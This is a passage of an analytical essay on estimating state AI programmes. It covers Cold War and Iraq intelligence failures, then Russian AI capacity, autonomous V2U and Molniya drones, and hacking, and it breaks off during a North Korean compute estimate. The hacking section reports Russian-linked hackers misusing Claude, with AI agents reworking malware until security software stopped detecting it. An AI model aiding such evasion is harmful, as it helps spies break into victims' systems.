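Indicators work best when analysts choose them before the evidence arrives, since afterwards almost anything can seem to fit. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), describes a successful case. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts counted ten Soviet tests of intercontinental missiles and expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. By August 1959 the Soviet Union had conducted only 15 more. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and dropped the earlier view that it was a crash effort.

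A dissenting team, whose job is to attack the draft, can catch mistakes that its writers have stopped noticing, but it needs to see all the evidence. In early 1960 the US Air Force briefed other agencies on its list of suspected Soviet missile sites but had not shared the supporting data with the committee responsible for reviewing them. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to request the briefing in writing. Dissenters also need to be independent. The missile estimate of August 1960 contained 36 dissenting footnotes, which, according to Parkinson and Potter, supported the short-term interests of the individual services.

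A badly written judgement can waste all this work:

> We assess with high confidence that Country X could probably be using AI-enabled drones, a growing threat.

This sentence mixes confidence with probability, and "could" weakens "probably" until a reader can't tell what would prove it wrong. "AI-enabled" might refer to navigation or targeting, and "growing" has no baseline. A better version would be:

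> The attack drone that Country X introduced this year probably uses learned target recognition (55–80%). We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one recovered drone, which we assume X did not plant. We will lower the estimate to "unlikely" if the next three recovered drones lack the software.

The last sentence follows from the same arithmetic. If X would install the software in half its drones, there is a one-in-eight chance that three in a row would lack it. If the drone type doesn't use the software, all three would lack it. Finding three drones without it would therefore lower the estimate from 77% to about 30%.

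### The German bomb, the missile gap and Iraq

American fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory at the University of Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence on German work. Compton assumed that a capable opponent would make the same choices as his own side, an error known as mirror-imaging. Around the same time, German officials were deciding that a bomb would take too much effort.

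Historians still disagree about how much the German scientists understood. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue that the scientists never worked out how a bomb would function, and that a German bomb programme was "never started". The spending supports the second point. Germany spent an estimated 10 million marks on nuclear research, while the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, cost 2 billion dollars. Popp and colleagues calculate that a mark put about as much strain on the German economy as a dollar did on the American one, so by that measure the American effort was 200 times as large. By the end of the war, one American site, Oak Ridge, was using nearly 1% of the country's electricity, and Germany would have struggled to hide anything comparable.

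By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that German atomic work was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, refused to treat this as final, because the evidence was mostly negative and German scientists had shown an early interest in the subject. The matter was settled in November 1944, when an American mission found documents in Strasbourg that its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, later called irrefutable proof that Germany had no atomic weapons (Quinn, 2014, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*).

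The "missile gap" was the American belief, from about 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief. In February 1959 he announced that his country had begun to mass-produce the missiles, and the CIA accepted his claim as fact in a paper that June. Analysts had little other evidence, so they based their projections on what one or two factories could produce.

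| Date | Actual launchers | US estimate of early 1960 | Air Force dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The estimators had assumed the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6, the missile it kept testing. But the SS-6 was too unwieldy, and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, so Moscow deployed only a few. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study, Bird and Bird also blame self-interest, since the worst exaggerations came from the service likely to benefit most from a large threat. An AI assessor who turned a country's chip count directly into deployed weapons would repeat the mistake of treating capability as deployment.

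Some evidence suggested that the estimates were wrong. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but saw no trace of them. In April 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. The Air Force replied that the agencies were failing to collect the evidence.

That reply was reasonable while large parts of the Soviet Union remained unphotographed. If an analyst gives a hidden force a 50% chance of existing, and a search covers 30% of its possible locations, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 41%. A search that covers 95% lowers it to about 5%. Satellites provided that kind of coverage. The first successful mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures than all 24 U-2 spy-plane flights over the Soviet Union. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate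 of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was probably still too high.

American analysts made a different mistake about Iraq. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, had biological weapons, and probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the invasion, investigators found none of this. The WMD Commission considers the original hypothesis reasonable because Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons and obstructed inspectors. But analysts came to presume the hypothesis was true and began to demand proof that Iraq did not have such weapons.

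Their treatment of some aluminium tubes shows how this happened. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium, although specialists at the US Energy Department doubted it. The tubes matched the dimensions and material of those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story and treated it as evidence of a bomb programme. By Bayes' rule, the matching dimensions should have lowered the estimated probability of a bomb programme, and Iraq's answer should have barely changed it, because a country would give that answer whether it was making rockets or hiding a bomb.

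Nearly all the information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one man, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. CIA analysts gave his reports too much weight because they fitted what the agency already believed. The commission found that analysts had not changed their judgements under political pressure, but its mandate did not cover how politicians used those judgements.

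In a January 2006 review, the CIA blamed its analysts for failing to see events from the standpoint of "a paranoid dictatorship" (National Security Archive, 2012). According to an extract in Time, the agency also found that analysts give great weight to knowing that a party is an effective deceiver. Iraq had decided to cooperate more with inspectors, but its record of cheating made the change hard to believe. Someone assessing a state AI programme could make the same mistake by treating any lack of evidence as proof of skilful concealment.

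### The cost of each error

American intelligence has also underestimated its opponents. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, almost four years earlier than American experts had expected, according to Houghton. David (2020), a study of declassified CIA material, finds that the United States then missed practically every important Soviet missile breakthrough of the period, including Sputnik, the first satellite, although a U-2 did photograph the launch range three weeks before Moscow announced its first successful intercontinental missile test. After the Gulf War of 1991, analysts discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme had been far larger than any agency had thought.

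These surprises contributed to the later overestimates. Sputnik made the missile gap believable, and the discovery in 1991 influenced judgements about Iraq for the next decade. Analysts who have just missed something are likely to overcorrect, so agencies should be especially careful with estimates they make soon after a failure.

Underestimating a state AI programme leaves its victims unprepared. A hospital might not fix its software in time, or an army might train for the wrong kind of drone. Overestimating one wastes money and can start a race. Bird and Bird report that after the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. The Americans were ahead by 1961, and probably as early as 1959. The dispute also pushed Washington into riskier spying, including the U-2 flight that the Soviet Union shot down in May 1960.

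The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) calls such efforts "mistaken sprints". It accepts that some sprints for new weapons are justified and recommends collecting more intelligence and assessing it soberly. An exaggerated report of a secret Chinese project today could persuade American developers to shorten their safety testing, increasing the danger from their own models.

Suppose that defending against a new weapon costs $1 billion and prevents a loss of $10 billion if the weapon exists. The defence is worthwhile if the chance that the weapon exists is above 10%. If the defence also provokes the rival into a build-up that costs the defender another $4 billion, that chance has to exceed 50%. The minister should make this calculation after receiving an honest estimate of the chance from the analyst. Groves may have been right to keep working while a small chance of a German bomb remained.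 But an analyst who reports 50% instead of 5% to be safe is making the minister's decision without saying so.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a US government project to build artificial general intelligence include a body to track adversaries' progress. The missile gap is a good reason to keep that body's budget separate from the project's, because the project would benefit from an alarming estimate.

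### The dispute over Chinese AI

Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese technology, has long argued that Western observers overestimate Chinese AI. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) reported his argument at a time when many people thought China was close to taking the lead. In testimony to the US Senate, Ding (2023) described a "diffusion deficit", meaning that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy. He argued that observers had overestimated Soviet science after the Second World War for the same reason, because they measured only innovation.

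Others point to the interests of those raising the alarm. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race in advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who used the Chinese threat to argue against AI safety regulation. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from Ding's newsletter ChinAI, accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about China as religious doctrine. The company had published a paper in May calling for tighter controls on chips for Chinese labs, its competitors.

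These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't show that they are false. The best evidence against Ding's side is that outside tests by CAISI and others put the best Chinese models only months behind the American frontier. Western observers have also underestimated China. When DeepSeek's R1 model became popular in January 2025, investors were so surprised that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

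Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* compares claims about a Chinese race to artificial general intelligence with the missile gap. The comparison fits secret projects, where hawks can make claims that nobody outside China can check. It is much weaker for published Chinese models, because anyone can download and test them, whereas American analysts in 1960 could not visit a Soviet launch site.

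Little evidence therefore supports the charge of overestimation for the models that Chinese companies publish. The charge is more plausible for the use of these models in the economy and the armed forces, which no benchmark measures. Even there, a diffusion deficit could slow an army that has to retrain thousands of officers but would hardly hold back a hacking unit of thirty people.

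## A worked assessment of Russia

Russian forces launch thousands of drones a month with some AI on board, but no Russian company trains a language model that rivals the best American or Chinese ones. A single rating of Russian AI would obscure this difference, so an assessor does better to ask whether Russia can train a frontier model by the end of 2027, how far its drones already choose their own targets, and how much more its officers, hackers, propagandists and censors can do with AI than without it. The Estonian service expects no Russian attack on NATO in the coming year, so for now most of the harm falls on Ukraine, on the targets of Russian espionage and on Russians themselves.

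### Plans, institutions and people

In 2017 Vladimir Putin declared that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. His national AI strategy, issued in 2019 and updated in 2024, is more modest. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), it names the United States and China as the leaders and concentrates on applying algorithms others have developed. Most of its targets for 2030 measure how widely AI is used. The government wants 95% of priority industries to be ready for AI, 80% of workers to understand its basics, and the market for AI services to reach 60 billion rubles a year, up from 12 billion in 2022. Meeting the target of one exaflop of computing power would at best let Russia train a rough equivalent of a model that Meta released in 2024.

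Russia could meet some of these targets and still fall further behind. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026) puts the domestic market for AI software at 25 billion rubles in 2025. If the planners' target refers to this market, it has grown by about 28% a year since 2022 and needs to grow by only 19% a year from now on to meet the target.

Putin has tried to speed up AI development by centralising its management. In November 2025 he called for a national headquarters to push generative AI into every region and industry, and a month later his prime minister announced a proposal for one. On 26 February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission to oversee domestic language models, computing centres, electronics and the energy they need. Its members include the defence minister, the head of the FSB (the domestic security service), economic officials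 and Yandex, the country's largest internet company. The membership shows who will have a say when the army and civilian firms compete for scarce chips, but the number of chips available remains unclear.

Russia already had an AI headquarters, which the government set up in 2023 and which works with the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. Sokolov reports in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* that its website puts Russia three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. Officials seldom volunteer that their country is behind, so the figure deserves more trust than a boast, although specialists who want a larger budget also have a reason to describe a wide gap.

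Official Russian timetables can be unreliable, as the AI law of July 2026 shows. In February 2025 a deputy prime minister said that the government would introduce no such law for at least two years. The government published a draft in March 2026, and Russia adopted its first law regulating AI in late July. According to CSIS, the draft required AI to be developed and trained inside Russia, gave the security services a role in certifying it, and exempted defence and security uses. If the final law kept the exemption, it places no limits on the programmes that worry other countries most. bne IntelliNews sees the law as an inadvertent admission that Russia has almost no "sovereign AI" to regulate.

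The main domestic language models are Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, the best Russian model ranked 25th in late 2025 on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini ranked higher, even though Russian developers should have an advantage in their own language. Some of the leading Russian models are adaptations of Chinese ones. The LM Arena rankings reflect which answers users prefer, so they don't measure a model's hacking ability.

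Russian officials have said that at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and have not returned. Anna Fedosova, who worked in the Russian technology sector and has since co-founded a company in Prague, estimates that 70–80% of the most talented AI workers have gone. Her estimate is one emigrant's impression, but Arkady Volozh, the sector's best-known entrepreneur, has also left. He founded Yandex and now sells computing power to Microsoft from the Netherlands.

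Samuel Bendett, who studies Russia at the American research organisation CNA, is more optimistic in World Finance's *Russia's other AI war*. He thinks the country still has a strong pool of mathematicians and engineers, and that its weakness is hardware. Both views can be right, because training a frontier model takes a few hundred people with rare experience, while many graduates have the skills to adapt a published image-recognition program for a drone.

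### Chips for data centres and chips for drones

Sanctions have hurt Russia's ability to train large models. The Journal analysed United Nations trade data and found that imports of graphics processors and other chips essential for AI were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war. China and Hong Kong supplied 22% of them in 2021 and 92% in 2024. Russia hopes to make 28-nanometre chips at home by 2030, which the leading manufacturers could make in 2011.

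Trade data miss goods that sellers smuggle or mislabel. CSIS cites reports that Indian companies shipped Russia servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips and other components. At $25,000 each, that sum would buy up to 12,000 H100s, more than the 10,000 processors the industry counted in Russian data centres in March 2025. The buyers probably paid a premium, and some of the money went on other parts, but the industry's count may still be too low. Even twice that count would be far from the frontier, since a single Google site has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s.

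Running a model takes much less hardware than training one. In December 2025 the Russian company Delta Computers presented a server with room for 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which exporters may not sell to Russia. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a full server could hold a model with 2 trillion parameters at 8 bits each. A ministry with one such machine could run most of the published Chinese models on a closed network. Sokolov found the specifications in the company's data sheet, which doesn't show how many servers Delta has built.

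Drones need a different kind of chip. To find out where Russia gets them, CSIS used a Ukrainian military intelligence database of more than 5,350 electronic components from recovered Russian weapons. It selected the 705 components that came from unmanned aircraft and could support AI.

| Component | Number | Share from US companies | Other large suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | 57% | Switzerland, over 20% |
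| Memory | 122 | 69% | |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% | China, 16%; Japan, 15% |

Overall, American companies account for about 56% of the parts and Chinese companies for less than 9%.

These figures show whose designs Russian drones rely on, but not who sold the parts to Russia. CSIS assigns each part to the country where its manufacturer is headquartered. It also names China as the main channel through which Western chips have reached Russia since 2022. Counting parts by where they were made gives a different result. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes most of the parts in one Russian attack drone as made in China. The drone's computer combines an American Nvidia module with a board from the Chinese company Leetop.

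The 705 parts aren't a random sample either. Investigators can only list what survives a crash, and they may examine a new model more closely than the thousandth copy of an old one. CSIS gives every part equal weight and includes every processor that could support AI, so a cheap chip counts as much as an Nvidia computer. The sample therefore doesn't show that 57% of the computing power in Russian drones is American, or how many of the drones used AI. It does establish that American designs reach Russian drones in quantity despite the sanctions. The supply seems to continue, since Ukrainian investigators found 93 foreign-made components in the new Geran-5, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*.

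A module for a drone costs a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia says resellers offer it widely. Export controls can keep a data centre short of thousands of large chips far more easily than they can stop someone from mailing a box of small ones.

### No contender, or a successful user

The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, and they are a better guide to what a Russian agency can use than GigaChat's ranking. CSIS finds that Russian developers already build on them. Large companies tend to build on GigaChat or YandexGPT, while startups and research groups prefer Llama, Mistral, Qwen or DeepSeek.

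The economist Aleksei Kiselev, as reported by bne IntelliNews, is pessimistic about Russian AI because the country's institutions are weak. He argues that founders build their companies abroad because they can't rely on Russian courts to protect a successful one, so more chips or talent wouldn't give Russia a rival to OpenAI. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, agrees that Russia lags in frontier models but sees it becoming a leader in applying machine learning to war.

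Each reading is partly right, as two Russian drone makers show. Kronshtadt, which depends on state contracts, promised in 2021 that its Grom aircraft would direct a swarm of ten smaller drones. CSIS found no evidence that the company ever fielded such a swarm, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. Volunteer engineers first built the Molniya, a cheap foam and plywood drone, in their garages. The state financed mass production after it proved effective at the front. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets, an older attack drone that costs around $50,000. Even at $5,000 each, the price of the best-equipped Molniya, the Molniya-2s would have cost about half as much as the Lancets.

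Kiselev's argument explains why there is no Russian OpenAI better than it predicts Russia's use of AI in the war. A chatbot company needs investors and foreign customers, but the army can buy useful drones however well or badly the courts work. Still, "leader" is too strong. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, describes how both Russia and Ukraine struggled with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025, and instead expanded their use of drones controlled through fibre-optic cables. Ukraine is also testing drones that choose their own targets. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Russia is good at mass-producing simple AI once someone has shown that it works.

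### The V2U and the question of full autonomy

The mass-produced Molniya drone needs a pilot to choose its target by marking an object on the screen. The software then follows the object by its contrast and movement, so the drone can finish the attack if jamming cuts the link. The software doesn't distinguish a tank from a tractor. A fully autonomous drone would also find and choose the target itself.

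In April 2026 CSIS judged that Russia had likely fielded such a drone, the V2U. Ukrainian military intelligence says it first noticed the type at a public event in Kazan in September 2024, and published details in June 2025. The V2U carries a warhead of about 3 kilograms for 40 to 60 kilometres. CSIS relies on three kinds of evidence:

- **No operator link.** Units that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network. Units from October and November had none.
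- **Onboard computing.** The drone carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for AI, and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a free program that finds types of object it has learned from example pictures.
- **Observed behaviour.** In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route when they came upon vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. Others have flown in formation and regrouped after losses, perhaps by recognising marks painted on each other's wings.

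Without using classified information, CSIS researchers compared Russian official documents, leaders' statements and posts from more than 150 Telegram channels, many of them run by engineers who support the war, with interviews of Ukrainian soldiers, and consulted foreign specialists on the Russian military. This method catches some exaggerations. For example, the maker of the Lancet credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that a human had probably steered the final approach.

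The sources on the V2U are less independent of one another. Ukrainians recovered the drones, examined the software and described the attacks, and much of the public reporting relies on one radio specialist, Serhii Beskrestnov. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* takes its figure of 30 to 50 V2U flights a day in May 2025 from his posts. Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* cites him for the report that at least three units had no modem. Ukraine also benefits when foreign governments find Russian drones alarming.

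Other explanations fit parts of the evidence. The attack in May 2025, the most striking behaviour, came before anyone had found a drone without a modem. According to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, Ukrainian military intelligence itself said that an operator could fly the early version through a Ukrainian SIM card. Pilots who saw the crowd on their screens could have ordered the attack. The formation flying may need only a rule to keep the neighbouring drone in view, and CSIS concedes that its account of the wing marks is an inference.

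The missing modems could also have innocent explanations. One version of the V2U has no warhead and lands by parachute, so it can return with its pictures instead of transmitting them. A strike drone could also navigate to a preset point by comparing its camera picture with stored images of the ground. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, notes that American Tomahawk missiles did this in the 1980s. YOLOv5 counts against that explanation, since a drone that only flies to a fixed point doesn't need to recognise vehicles. But three units are a small sample for a drone that may fly a thousand times a month, and Mezha doesn't say how many units with modems turned up in the same weeks.

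In February 2026 Beskrestnov reported a V2U with a Chinese mesh modem. Drones with these modems relay signals to one another, and Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* explains that an operator can use the chain to control a drone in real time. CSIS describes "a clear transition toward fully autonomous operation" in its account of the V2U, but doesn't discuss this find. Russia may be making both versions, or its engineers may have found that they still wanted a human to watch. The modem weakens the idea that Russia is moving steadily towards autonomy, though it doesn't prove that the earlier units had a pilot.

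Better evidence came from a different drone, a Molniya that struck near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports for The New York Times that operators had programmed it to fly to the petrol station and then pick its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks, but it hit a wall. Ukrainian officials say the drone's computer was unencrypted and contained pictures of the terrain and code listing the types of target it had learned to attack. The drone had no antenna. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable wouldn't need one either, but investigators would probably have noticed the spool.

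Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the evidence, adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. It also notes that the reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but that the article doesn't show the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed from the reporters' photographs that the modules were its own. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but the same computer is also used in piloted weapons. The list of target types and the lack of any link are stronger evidence of autonomy. Bondar also wrote CSIS's study of Russian command software, so her comment isn't independent of the think tank's judgement.

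After the finds of late 2025, an analyst might have thought there was an even chance that Russia had attacked with drones that chose their own targets. If February's modem was 1.25 times more likely to turn up if that claim is false, the odds fall from 1 to 0.8, a probability of 44%. If July's finds from Zaporizhzhia are ten times more likely when the claim is true, the odds then rise to 8, a probability of 89%. The factor of ten would be larger if a laboratory outside Ukraine had read the code.

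The Zaporizhzhia drone fits the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon, because it was built to select an object and strike it without human intervention. But its autonomy was narrow, because people chose the petrol station. A drone that searches a road for anything resembling a lorry to strike would be a much bigger step. Ukraine says Russia has run such tests in the city since May 2026.

### Command software and the armaments programme

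Russian officers have more automation than AI. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes the most widespread system, Glaz/Groza, which volunteers seem to have developed in 2023. A drone operator using Glaz places a crosshair on a target and presses once. The program works out the coordinates and sends them to a colleague's tablet, where Groza uses standard firing tables to calculate the range and angle for the guns. After the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact and Groza corrects the aim. The time from detection to impact has fallen from hours to a few minutes. Most of that gain comes from ordinary arithmetic and a data link, so an assessor shouldn't credit it to AI.

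AI may matter more in how the army uses its drone recordings. Since mid-2025 the defence ministry has collected drone footage, flight data and strike results in a database that links each flight to the pilot's personal number. Instructors can use it to follow a pilot's progress, and engineers can train recognition software on the footage. The main public evidence for this system is a ministry video, which CSIS considers most likely propaganda.

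Russian military authors rate their own technology on a nine-step scale of readiness. They give image and sound analysis 6 to 9, meaning it works in the field or nearly does, and text analysis only 1 to 3. The weakness in text analysis matters because commanders spend over 55% of their planning time on documents. But a current open-weight model can summarise a Russian staff paper, so the low rating probably reflects a lack of software the army has certified for secret material more than a lack of suitable models. The army could fix this quickly if it relaxed its certification rules.

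In early 2025 Russian scholars estimated that Russian forces were 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in drone-management software. In response, the defence ministry announced a system called Svod that August and planned to test it in the autumn. An earlier system with similar aims had failed in the field because of unreliable data links and jamming. On paper, all these plans leave decisions to the commander, with AI advising.

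The state armaments programme for 2027 to 2036 could change priorities for a decade, but it is classified. In June 2025 Putin ordered its drafters to make AI a central part of it. Sokolov, citing the state news agency TASS, says the final version provides for AI in areas including air defence, space, communications, command systems, robots and strategic nuclear forces. Sokolov fears experiments with AI in nuclear command, but the phrase "strategic nuclear forces" could equally refer to navigating the Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, or to scheduling maintenance. An assessor should record AI in Russian nuclear command as "unknown" until better evidence appears.

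### Hackers, propagandists and censors

Russian military intelligence has built a Chinese open-weight model into malware, as the APT28 case showed. KCSI explains that this can make attacks harder to detect, because security software often recognises an attack by its pattern and a model can write different commands for each victim. However, the malware has to contact an outside service, and defenders can watch for that traffic or block it.

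The fullest record of Russian hackers' use of AI comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The company describes an espionage group whose methods and targets match those of Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group used Claude at every stage, from choosing victims to sorting stolen data. When a security product detected its malware, AI agents altered the malware until the product no longer detected it. The human operators mainly adjusted the instructions. Anthropic found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and found evidence that it had taken mail from at least eight.

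These records cover December 2025 to August 2026, after Putin had insisted that the security services and the army rely only on Russian AI. Either the order didn't apply to hackers or they ignored it. The group also stole a complete software kit for a drone vision system and spent several days taking it apart. This may help the drone programme, though Anthropic doesn't report that any Russian drone has used the kit. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions another case from the same report, in which freelancers in Russia worked on an autonomous swarm of attack drones, which fits the way the Molniya began.

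Account records are good evidence of how the hackers used AI, but weaker evidence of how much it helped them. A service this capable broke into ministries long before Claude existed, so judging the benefit requires an estimate of how many victims it would have had without Claude, which Anthropic doesn't give.

Assessing influence operations raises the same problem with baselines. KCSI notes that OpenAI and Google have repeatedly suspended accounts linked to Russian disinformation campaigns. This shows that the operators use American models, but not what they achieve with them. Sopo Gelava, who studies disinformation at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, told World Finance that AI has not revolutionised this work but has made it far easier to scale.

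Reach was recorded in one case, a network of TikTok accounts that attacked Moldova's government with AI-generated content. Gelava's laboratory found the network, and according to World Finance its accounts had 158,556 followers and more than 26.3 million interactions. That is roughly eleven interactions for each of Moldova's 2.4 million or so people, so many must have come from repeat viewers, foreigners or automated accounts. Moscow still didn't get the result it wanted in the 2025 election.

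At home, the state can make people use its systems. The communications regulator has 2.27 billion rubles (about $30 million) for software that uses machine learning to filter internet traffic and find the tools Russians use to get round censorship. That is about as much as all Russian AI companies raised in venture capital in 2024. Cities are adding facial recognition cameras, with about 1,000 more planned for Yekaterinburg alone by the end of June 2026. Bendett thinks the internet blocking also harms Russia's own developers by cutting off their access to foreign software and data.

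### Six judgements

The probability terms are ODNI's, and each forecast runs to the end of 2027.

| Judgement | Confidence | Indicator that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| There is almost no chance (1–5%) that a Russian developer will match the best American or Chinese models with one it trains in Russia. | High. Trade data, chip counts, user votes and Russian specialists' own estimates agree. | Outside testers place such a model within six months of the frontier, or investigators find a Russian site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. |
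| Russia has very likely (80–95%) attacked with drones that chose their exact target without an operator. | Moderate. Several kinds of physical evidence agree, but nearly all of it comes from Ukrainian officials. | An independent laboratory finds a hidden radio link, or finds that the software only matched a stored picture of one chosen target. |
| Such drones are unlikely (20–45%) to make up a tenth of Russian strike-drone launches in any month. | Low. Published reports mention drones without a link but don't count those with one. | Of 100 strike drones recovered in a month, more than ten can recognise targets but have neither a radio nor a fibre-optic link. |
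| Russian headquarters are unlikely (20–45%) to use language models widely to plan operations. | Low. The evidence is mostly from Russian military journals, and models improve faster than journals appear. | The defence ministry certifies a language model for secret documents or adds one to officers' courses. |
| AI likely (55–80%) lets Russian intelligence services break into more organisations than they otherwise would. | Moderate. Account records show the use in detail, but not the hackers' earlier rate of success. | A group that loses access to AI keeps up the same rate of break-ins. |
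| A Russian influence operation that uses AI is very unlikely (5–20%) to decide a national election in the EU. | Low. Researchers can count reactions but rarely changed votes. | Surveys after an election trace to the operation a shift larger than the winner's margin. |

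## A worked assessment of North Korea

On 29 October 2026 Kim Jong Un toured an exhibition of attack drones at a seaside resort. The same day, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea two days later. Nearly everything outsiders know about the exhibition comes from North Korean state media, while the account of the theft comes from Binance and investigators. Most of the evidence on North Korean AI is similarly split between the government's publicity for its weapons and foreign companies' reports on its hackers.

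North Korea has no known large language model of its own, so an assessor can't rank one the way users rank Russia's GigaChat. It is more useful to ask which models North Koreans can run, how much more money they make by using them, and whether the country's weapons can do what official speeches claim.

### Universities, students and chips

The fullest public account of the country's research institutions is *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research*, one of two studies Hyuk Kim wrote in 2024 for 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea. It is now almost three years old and draws on scientific journals, state media and company flyers. The government founded an AI research institute in 2013, and Kim Il Sung University opened a centre for work such as voice and text recognition a year later. Many universities have introduced AI courses since 2018. One company, staffed mainly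 by researchers from Kim Il Sung University and Kim Chaek University of Technology, launched two phones in 2020 that it says can recognise faces and voices.

Much of the research Hyuk Kim describes is civilian, such as forecasting droughts and arranging fuel rods in a reactor, but one paper from 2022 has a clear military use. In it, two North Korean scientists used reinforcement learning to train a program to fight simulated battles. The program earned rewards for winning, for the share of its shells that hit the enemy, and for the share of the battle it survived. These rewards suggest it was trained for a small artillery fight, not for planning a whole war. The paper cites a Chinese study of air combat whose lead author works for a military institution, but this only shows that the scientists had read the study. Hyuk Kim also links the North Korean paper's lead author to earlier work with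 Chinese co-authors, but that link depends on a matching name and could be wrong.

His second study, which counted the country's AI papers, also used the lists of co-authors to identify foreign collaborators, who came from 45 institutions in at least 12 countries. Most of the North Korean work came from the same two universities and the National Academy of Science. 38 North notes that many of the papers with countries other than China had little to do with AI. The study found no sign that the joint work had direct military uses.

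The dates of these papers are poor evidence of sanctions-breaking. The UN Security Council banned most scientific cooperation with North Korea in November 2016, but the 2017 paper on controlling robot motors drew on the same Chinese grants as one from 2016, so the work may have finished before the ban. One of its North Korean authors had a doctorate from a Chinese university. An engineer with that training may be more useful to the programme than the paper, and would remain so even without publishing again.

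More recent evidence suggests that North Korea is also learning in other ways. It has sent students to Russia, though an assessor would need to know what they study and what jobs they take afterwards. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains*, from February 2026, describes IT workers who look for jobs at foreign AI companies, where they get paid while they learn. It also cites reports of new AI research units near the leading universities. One is Research Center 227, which belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main foreign intelligence service. The location would make it easy to recruit graduates. 38 North says only that such centres "appear" to combine skills from abroad with domestic work. Nobody has published the centre's budget, staff list or results.

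Hardware is harder for North Korea to get than knowledge. Since 2017, UN sanctions have banned exports of machinery and electrical equipment, including computers, to the country. Hyuk Kim warned in 2024 that North Korea could get around these controls on physical goods by renting computing power.

North Korea now has enough money to make this a serious possibility. One per cent of the Binance haul is $63 million. At the late-November price of $7.19 an hour, it would rent 1,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year. Each can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits, so at 40% utilisation they would perform

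1,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP

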